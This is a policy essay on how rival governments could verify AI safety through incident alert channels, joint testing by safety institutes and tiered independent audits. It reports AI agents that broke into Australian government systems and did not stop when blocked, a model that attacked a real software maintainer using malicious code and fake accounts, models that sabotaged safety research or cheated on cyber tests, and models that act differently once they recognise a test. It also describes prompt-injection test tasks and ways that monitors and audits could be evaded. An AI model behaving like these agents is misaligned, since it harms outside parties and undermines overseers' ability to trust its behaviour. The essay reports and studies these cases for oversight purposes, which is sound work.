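OpenAI's alert went badly even though the company was writing to a friendly government that it hoped to do business with. Two rival governments would need to agree in advance on at least five matters: what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to require an alert, how soon the alert is due, who receives it, and what the sender and recipient then owe each other.

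OpenAI's review found activity at four Australian bodies, and these cases are a good test of any definition of a reportable incident. At Services Australia, the model clearly broke in. At the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, it used a public mapping tool, and the server returned logs and configuration data. At Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key they had found, and OpenAI could not tell how much of the information was meant to be accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get round access controls and failed, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. A duty to report "unauthorised access" would cover Services Australia and omit the institute, while its application to the bureau and the health department would be open to legal dispute. If the duty also covered failed attempts, it would include the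 institute, but probably also many trivial failures at other websites.

A threshold separates the incidents that justify waking an official from those that can wait for a monthly list. The amount of damage is the most natural measure, but it might have excluded the Medicare case, because investigators have found no sign that the model reached anyone's medical records. Australia still treated the case as a matter for the prime minister. The government was alarmed that an agent had not stopped when it was blocked and had entered a state system. A useful threshold would therefore also consider whose system an agent entered and whether its operator had lost control of it.

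The deadline for an alert depends on when the clock starts. If a rule allowed three days from the intrusion, OpenAI would have broken it in June without knowing that anything had happened. If the three days ran from when a developer confirmed the facts, the developer could postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. Starting the clock when staff first record a suspected incident avoids both problems, and in this case would have required an alert by about 15 August. The first message could be short and provisional, with corrections to follow. The sender would sometimes raise a false alarm, but the recipient could start protecting its systems.

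Contacts are the easiest item to arrange, and problems with them caused some of the most avoidable delay in Australia. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, acknowledged that the mailbox was prone to hoaxes, so its staff had reason to be cautious about a surprising email. Governments can avoid this by each naming an office that answers at any hour and can confirm who is calling. They also need to decide who in each government is told next. The AI Safety Institute was among the last to know, though it presumably had some of the most relevant expertise.

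Finally, an alert is of limited use if the sender can refuse to discuss it. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence. A government that suspects it has been attacked would want a right to both, including the logs of what the agent did. The recipient should also have duties, such as acknowledging the alert and not publishing details before the weakness is repaired. The Australian emails show a similar concern about timing, as government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

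### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), said the next exchange would take place by November and included only one sentence on the channel. China's one-page statement also gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two countries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Neither government's statement explains which line an official should use if an AI agent enters a military network.

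The governments use different names for the subject. The fact sheet uses "super intelligence" and reports that both leaders agreed to the term. Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese foreign ministry still writes "AI". The difference is probably only branding, but it could matter in a dispute. Few people would call the agent that entered the Medicare portal a superintelligence, so an official who did not want to report a similar case could argue that a channel for "SI incidents" did not cover it.

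Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel in meetings before the summit, gave the fullest American description of it on 10 November. He called it a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how it would work. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) had found the same gaps in September.

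| What a channel needs | Example of a question it must answer | What the two governments have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Does the theft of a model count? | None |
| Threshold | How bad must an intrusion be? | "Serious", without a measure |
| Deadline | How many hours, counted from when? | Bessent expects swift notice; no number |
| Named contacts | Which office answers at night? | None |
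| Duty to answer | Must the sender hand over logs? | None |

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not describe how the channel would operate. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The White House had not yet released its own account of the meeting when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

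The project therefore continued after Shenzhen, but the governments had not publicly settled any of the missing details. They may have settled some privately. The channel could work with telephone numbers and names kept secret, and there would be nothing improper in that. A secret definition of an incident is more of a problem, because developers in both countries have to know what they must report to their own governments.

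This dependence on developers is the channel's least discussed weakness. Suppose the agent had been looking for medicine spending in Guangdong instead of Victoria, and Chinese security staff had traced the intrusion to an American company in July. Beijing would have asked about it through the channel. The American official would have called OpenAI, which had not yet searched its records, and the official would have truthfully replied that nobody knew. Beijing would have had good reason to take this as evasion. A government can only pass on what its companies have found and reported, so an alert channel between states needs a reporting duty for companies in each state. At the time of the September summit, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails for AI companies because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

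Even a well-informed official would have trouble being believed. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. An early alert can help, because an attacker has little reason to reveal an intrusion that the victim has not noticed. A warning that comes before discovery is therefore fairly good evidence of an accident, and much better evidence than one that comes after. OpenAI's email was late, but it still had this advantage because Australian systems had not detected the agent. The longer a sender takes over internal checks, the greater the risk that the victim discovers the intrusion first.

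Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention such an exchange. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, thought cooperation might begin with technical information that gives away nothing sensitive. Testing methods fit that description, because each side could learn about a better test without revealing how its own models performed. For the same reason, the exchange would provide little evidence that either side uses the tests. Like the earlier promises to test before release, it would also not cover intrusions during training and evaluation, such as the one in Australia.

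### Silence and the value of a record

The Medicare case suggests that a rival's reports are worth requesting even though the rival can delay, omit and mislead. OpenAI's email had faults, but it was how Australia found out about the breach, and without it Australia might still not know. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems missed the breach.

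A report also commits its author to an account that others can contradict. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, and anyone can now compare this with the statement of 28 September. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to Australian lawmakers, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. When a member of parliament asked whether staff had used AI to write the email, Kwon said he did not think so but offered to check. Guardian Australia then learned that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of it, Antena 3 reported. This detail is trivial, but it shows how a specific answer gives journalists and legislators something to test. Independent auditors with access to the company's records could test such answers more systematically.

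A duty to report also changes what an accuser has to prove. A government that wants to hold a developer responsible for an intrusion would otherwise have to show that the developer caused it through carelessness or intent, which may require a long technical investigation. Under a duty to report, the government only has to show that the developer knew about the intrusion and did not report it. In the Medicare case, an internal record dated 12 August and an email dated 10 September would be nearly enough. Between rival states, an informant or the victim's own logs might supply the first date. Concealment becomes a violation even if the incident was a harmless accident, so employees who know of a concealed incident have a clear rule to point to.

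None of this helps much when no report arrives. From 18 June until some time in August, OpenAI said nothing because it did not know what its model had done. It knew by 12 August at the latest, but still said nothing. The Australian government could not have told whether OpenAI was unaware of an incident, was not disclosing one, or had none to report.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 50 per cent chance of a reportable incident in any three months and notices 60 per cent of its incidents. If it honestly reports everything it notices, it will be silent in 70 per cent of three-month periods, and it will have missed an incident in 29 per cent of those silent periods. A developer that conceals everything is always silent. A government that starts out thinking the developer equally likely to be honest or dishonest learns little from one silent period, which should lower its estimate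 of the chance of honesty only from 50 to 41 per cent.

With better monitoring, an honest developer's silence would be stronger evidence that no incident had occurred. If the developer noticed 95 per cent of its incidents, only about 5 per cent of its periods without an alert would contain one. OpenAI has since restricted its research models' access to the internet, and it says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare intrusion and called staff to review it. Another government cannot confirm this claim from the absence of alerts, because a developer with poor monitoring would send no alerts either.

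Publicity further discourages developers from searching for incidents. OpenAI searched its old records, found the intrusion and disclosed it, then faced a parliamentary hearing and possible police action. A developer that never searched would have nothing to disclose. Governments that rank companies or countries by the number of incidents they report would therefore penalise those that search hardest. They can reduce this effect by requiring developers to submit regular statements, even when there is nothing to report, that say which runs they searched and how. A developer that had not searched would then have to admit it or make a false written statement.

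## Joint testing of AI models by several governments

A government that doubts what it reads about a model can run its own tests or rely on another government's. In joint testing, institutes from several countries test the same model, compare results and look for the cause of any difference. Each learns whether the others' methods are sound, which helps it decide how far to trust their later results on models it cannot test.

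Governments need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. The British and American institutes examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment in late 2024, a few months after agreeing to share access to models. Once a model is on the market, a foreign government can usually test it without consent. In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The test gave both governments their own evidence about a Chinese product, but it didn't cover the models that Chinese developers keep in-house.

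### The International Network

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not a member.

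The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations that help governments understand AI risks and suggest ways to reduce them. They run tests together and write guidance for other evaluators. The Network has no inspectors and does not rule on whether a state or company has kept a commitment. Its members depend on their own national laws or developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models.

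### Three joint exercises

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They wanted to learn whether three competent teams would get the same result, so they chose public tests that were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams got different results.

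On a set of school arithmetic problems, the model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in America's. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same examples. The teams did not find the cause of the differences until they exchanged code and logs. Their software extracted answers from the model's text in different ways and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent, which means its original error rate had been more than two and a half times as high.

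A reading test produced an even larger gap, this time without a bug. On a measure that combines precision with completeness, the American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The American team had refined its instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two gave basic instructions. The scores therefore measure slightly different things, which a minister who saw only the scores would not know. The American team also tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

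Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards that work in one language also work in others. The Network published early results in February 2025 and a full report, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), in June. The institutes gave more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, to two open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models' behaviour varied substantially between languages, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Multilingual LLM Evaluations of 6,000 Prompts Advance Global Model Safety*. The United States, which had helped lead the first exercise, is not listed as a participant in this exercise or the next.

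The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents instead of chatbots. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but required the agent to read a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger.

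The larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 per cent. The best pass rates in the earlier chatbot exercise were about 99 per cent. The comparison suggests that agents are harder to make safe, but not every failure was dangerous. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to operate its tools, and about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English failed in such ways. The institutes also ran each task only once per model and language.

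Two other models graded the agents' work. They disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one case, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human graders counted this as partial compliance, but some of the automated graders counted it as a pass. Two governments that used different automated graders could therefore report different levels of safety from the same transcripts.

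In the other half of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 119 hacking challenges from two public collections, with ten attempts at each. On the easier collection, the models solved 49 and 57 per cent of the challenges in some attempts but not in others, so the result of a single attempt would have depended partly on chance. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. One challenge gave the wrong name for a file, which alone caused four of its ten attempts to fail.

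### What the members have agreed

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the members had agreed by February 2026. Evaluators should set a clear objective and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly. They should also check transcripts for faults, estimate uncertainty, report each evaluation separately, consider different languages and cultures, and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand. The members had not agreed on how much information to share or how to test a complete AI system, as opposed to the model inside it.

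The Network's first detailed guidance followed in July, when members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) addresses a problem that the reading test exposed. Evaluators who keep adjusting their prompts can end up fitting them to particular questions. The paper recommends adjusting prompts on one part of the test, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, and reporting results only from questions kept aside.

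However, the guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of capability. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of a model's inclination to misbehave, and experiments on whether a model helps people do harm. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results. A worried government would most want a common method for these subjects. The members plan to work on agents next.

### Why a result may not carry across borders

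If one country tells another that its testers could not get a new model to carry out a serious cyberattack, the second country needs to know how hard they tried. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, and it includes better prompts, better tools, more attempts and more computing. In the 2025 hacking exercise, doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. A year later, UK AISI found that raising the limits on computing changed how capable agents appeared and how fast the frontier seemed to advance. A limit that was high enough for one generation of models can therefore be too low for the next.

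The second country also has to ask whether the testers examined the product its own citizens use. Two companies can serve the same model with different capabilities because they compress it or limit how much text it can consider at once. A developer may also update the model after the test. Evaluators often test a model with its safeguards switched off to see what it could do if someone got round them. A government could ask for technical proof of which model the testers ran, but it would still have to compare that model with the one on sale.

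Even a well-run test cannot show that a capability is absent. A model that succeeds in 3 per cent of attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row, and a determined attacker can try thousands of times. The model may also have failed because a file was missing or because the testers did not think of the right approach. High scores can mislead too. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026, with models sometimes reaching the answer without doing the hacking the task was meant to measure.

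### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. In the 2025 exercise, a model invented an identity for a government application and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. The institutes counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent appeared to know that its surroundings were not real.

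In April 2026 UK AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment and tried to hide its location from it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The same month UK AISI tested whether Anthropic's models would continue sabotaging safety research if the sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 never. The institute urged caution about these results, partly because the models were increasingly aware of being evaluated.

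The most detailed evidence comes from an accident in UK AISI's own cyber testing in July. The institute had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Its written reasoning described the people it was attacking as simulated. The institute found no real-world harm.

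In October the institute published a study of why this happened, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task just before the attack, giving the model a summary of its earlier work. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator replaced the internet, so the model could not hurt anyone.

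After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this part of the study also frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would cause harm. A foreign government should therefore put little weight on tests that only ask a model what it would do or what is allowed.

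The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. They recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. For the cases where a model did not try, they recorded the usual reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
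|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

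The two models at the bottom both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if given an easier target, and a government that received only the score would not know this.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort such figures in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more freely, so GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is hard to interpret. But a model may behave better than usual if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these newer models had better values or were better at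 spotting the test. Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The difference could be large. Suppose a model recognises the test in 90 per cent of runs and never attacks when it does. If testers see attacks in 1 per cent of all runs, the model attacks in 10 per cent of the runs in which it does not recognise the test. Testers also cannot find the true level of awareness just by reading the model's reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered in 45 per cent of cases that the exercise tested alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as intended. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but NAAIMES also warns that a model can recognise a test without writing this down.

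Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. This is sensible because the model in the July incident said its surroundings were simulated and was wrong. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test. A state that receives a reassuring result from abroad should therefore ask how often the model suspected a test, and should probably distrust the result if nobody checked.

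### What to share and with whom

Canada's AI Safety Institute has made the most specific proposal on what evaluators should disclose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that they state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations and any conflict of interest. Besides the version number, a foreign reader needs to know which company served the model, whether its safeguards were on, which prompts and tools the testers tried, and how many attempts and how much computing power they allowed.

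The result also needs a margin of error. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. This margin covers only the choice of questions, so it would not have revealed the fault in Singapore's arithmetic test, which the teams found by reading one another's code and logs. The raw records are therefore probably the most valuable thing a government could ask for. NAAIMES recommends keeping complete logs of the model's work and of any automated grader's decisions, and the version of the code that produced them.

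Some test records are dangerous to share. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain correct instructions for building one, and a log of a successful attack on a model's safeguards shows others how to repeat it. The Canadian institute would give the public a general description of such a test, trusted governments more detail, and the developer whatever it needs to fix the weakness. Recipients who cannot see the questions could still learn how the testers wrote and validated them, and perhaps see harmless examples.

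The Canadian proposal makes openness the default and allows exceptions. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes caution the default for biology, with information going to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. Caution is the better default for biological weapons, where a disclosure cannot be undone, but it would be excessive for a reading test. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, likewise advises the two institutes to share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

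Evaluators also have to keep questions secret because developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, and a model that has seen the questions will score well without having the ability being tested. The Canadian institute thinks that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce this risk substantially, and that public institutes are well placed to hold the secret part.

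The study of the July incident shows how two parties with different interests can share sensitive records. UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. Each published its own analysis, and both found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated. This finding is more credible because Anthropic reached it too, even though it embarrassed the company. UK AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

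Rival governments would find joint testing harder, but they could begin as the Network did, by running the same harmless test on the same open model and exchanging the code and logs. Each would learn whether the other's evaluators are competent, but not whether those evaluators would report honestly on a model that only they can access.

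## Independent audits and levels of assurance

A government cannot test a model that exists only inside a foreign company, or tell from abroad whether the company's records are accurate. An independent auditor may be able to do both. In an audit, a qualified outsider systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to establish whether its statements are true or whether it meets a standard.

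The most ambitious plan for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January and since revised. It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a sceptical outsider should place in the auditor's conclusion. A high level does not mean the conclusion is favourable, since an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

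### From a claim to a safety case

Suppose a developer claims that it releases a model only after the model passes a set test for dangerous hacking ability. It could support this claim with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. The developer would have to show that the test can detect the danger, that each model passed, that customers receive the same version that passed, and that its list of models is complete.

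An auditor who checks only part of a company can reach a true finding and still mislead the reader. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole company by one part of it an abstraction error. Developers keep many models at once, including previews for partners, versions for single customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may find that the flagship model passed its test but miss a riskier version. The company may also change the product after the test. And if the company secures its model files poorly, a thief can run a copy without any of the safeguards, regardless of the release rule.

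### The four levels

The table gives the estimates from *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its authors describe the costs as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Who audits | Cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
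| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view inside key models; internal records; staff across the company | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including model weights, training data and decisions as they happen | Several accredited auditors, under an oversight body | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
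| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests on the model, reads its written reasoning, switches some of its safety filters on and off, and makes a limited attempt to break its safeguards. The auditor also reads documents the company supplies and interviews key staff about who is responsible for what. These checks can detect obvious hacking ability in a model about to go on sale, or paperwork that contradicts the company's policy, but not abilities that appear only with expert prompting, or whether staff follow the paperwork. For every other model, the auditor relies on the company's signed statement that the model passed. A foreign government would therefore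 learn something about one model but very little about the claim that every model is tested.

AAL-2 auditors depend less on the company's word. They repeat a sample of its tests, read release checklists and records of past incidents, and interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams to compare the rules with what people do. They look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and use statistical signatures to check that customers receive the model the auditors examined. They can catch carelessness, selective reporting of favourable results, and gaps between policy and practice. In the sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for this level, the auditors confirm that the company followed its release procedure "for this deployment", which is close to the release claim.

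An auditor who checks only a sample of models can miss skipped tests. Suppose the company released 100 versions of its models in a year and skipped the test for five of them. An auditor who checks 20 versions at random has a 32 per cent chance of missing all five. If the company skipped the test for only one version, the chance of missing it is 80 per cent. Both figures assume that the list of 100 is complete, but nobody can establish that at AAL-2, because the auditors cannot rule out undisclosed training runs or a determined effort to hide a system.

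AAL-3 closes most of this gap. The auditors stay for years, may examine any system or decision, and watch releases as they happen. They also compare the company's use of computing power with the models it has declared, so a large secret training run would show up as unexplained computing use. They would miss only a very sophisticated deception, for instance if someone had tampered with the monitoring equipment, several parties had colluded, or the chips had been compromised before they arrived. Brundage and colleagues think these possibilities would still stop a very suspicious reader from relying on AAL-3 when the stakes are highest.

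At AAL-4, the auditors assume that the company will try to cheat. Separate teams inspect sites at short notice, interview staff and offer bounties to whistleblowers. They take apart hardware samples to look for tampering, use hardware attestation (signed statements by machines about what they are running), and hire people to attack the verification system. The auditors should be able to find fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a model without its safeguards. They could still miss a method of evasion that no designer had thought of, or an unknown flaw in a well-studied form of cryptography.

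The cost estimate for AAL-4 is probably too low. UK AISI alone receives £66 million a year, and AAL-4 would require several expert teams to work continuously at each leading developer.

### What auditors have tried since

When it came out, the paper counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. METR went further in March 2026 with the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders get roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Evaluators later used similar access to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) judges both exercises limited, because the first was a pilot and the second concerned a single incident.

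In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. OpenAI then signed agreements with four organisations, which will see some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

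- METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Apollo Research will study whether selected models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

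Some of this access is at least as deep as AAL-2 requires, but the assignments are much narrower, and none includes checking that every release passed its test. An auditor with authority to look at anything in the company still seems some way off, so early 2027 now looks optimistic for AAL-3.

Access to staff may also be harder to secure than access to files. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Either way, an auditor who relies on interviews at AAL-2 needs to know whether interviewees fear for their jobs.

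The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the standard does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who build the systems. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage, whose colleagues helped write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed successor.

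*Comprehension Audits* describes the scope of the AALs as the broadest in the literature but finds that neither they nor any other proposal would audit whether a developer's staff understand what they have built. As AI systems do more of the research, a company might be able to produce every document for its release test even though none of its employees could explain why the model passed.

### Why AAL-4 is "treaty-grade"

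Financial auditors usually offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Auditing has no settled definition of a much higher level, so Brundage and colleagues borrowed one from arms control, where each side assumes that the other may use every opportunity to deceive it. They call evidence "treaty-grade" if it would convince a reader who makes that assumption. They have in mind an agreement between the United States and China on basic standards of safety and security.

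They judged AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote, partly because auditors would have to prove that nothing was missing. For the release claim, auditors would have to show that no untested copy of any model ever reached a user. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and acts this small leave little evidence for an auditor to find.

Secrecy complicates audits because the records that a suspicious reader most wants to see often contain trade secrets or information that would help an attacker. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried using secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a processor, to run tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography, would let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing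 the data, but they need too much computing to be practical for frontier models.

Even complete evidence would soon be out of date, because developers can change a system almost instantly. AAL-4 therefore requires equipment that reports any change that could undermine the auditors' conclusion, without revealing anything else. The estimate of late 2027 assumed that large investments in these methods would begin soon.

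### When the reader is another government

A foreign government receives an auditor's conclusion second-hand, so it has to judge the auditor as well as the company. It will probably start with who chose the auditor and who paid. Philanthropists and AI companies currently provide most of the money. A company that pays for an audit can hire a more lenient auditor next time, or reward a friendly one with early access to its next model. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that assessors may own shares in the companies they examine or hope to work for them later.

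Other professions treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. This limit would be difficult to apply to frontier AI. An auditor that divided its work equally among the six signatories of the White House document, and had no other clients, would earn almost 17 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors should take other clients too.

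From AAL-3 upwards, the paper proposes that someone other than the company should pay. This could be an insurer, a fund run by a regulator, the industry through a levy, or the businesses that use the AI models. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies are a precedent. They go back to an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. The paper found too little evidence to recommend a single funding model, but called for progress by the end of 2026. In October, CNBC still listed funding among the unanswered questions.

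These arrangements would reduce commercial pressure, but they would do little to reassure a rival state. If an American regulator ran the fund, China would be asked to trust an auditor that depends on the US government rather than on OpenAI. Private donations can raise similar doubts abroad. AVERI, the research institute that Brundage co-founded to promote AI auditing, had raised $7.5 million at its launch, including donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage sees these donors as insiders who want more accountability, but a Chinese official might see only American industry money.

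The right to choose an auditor therefore matters more to a rival government than who pays the auditor. AAL-4 already calls for several independently chosen teams, and each government could name one of them. If the teams agreed that the company had tested every release, both governments would have good reason to believe it. If the teams disagreed, the governments would at least know which records were in dispute.

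Security clearances make such mixed teams difficult. AAL-4 auditors may need clearances because they would see information that matters to national security, but the people a government trusts enough to clear are the least convincing to its rival. Export controls may also prevent foreign nationals from seeing some of the material. China requires companies to store personal information and "important data" locally, and to get official approval before sending it abroad. One way round these restrictions is to divide the sensitive material among auditors and have them read it on company premises, so that no foreigner sees enough to copy a model. Brundage and colleagues expect competing governments to refuse each other deep access, and they propose independent auditors as intermediaries. They note, however, that states have inspected each other's missile facilities.

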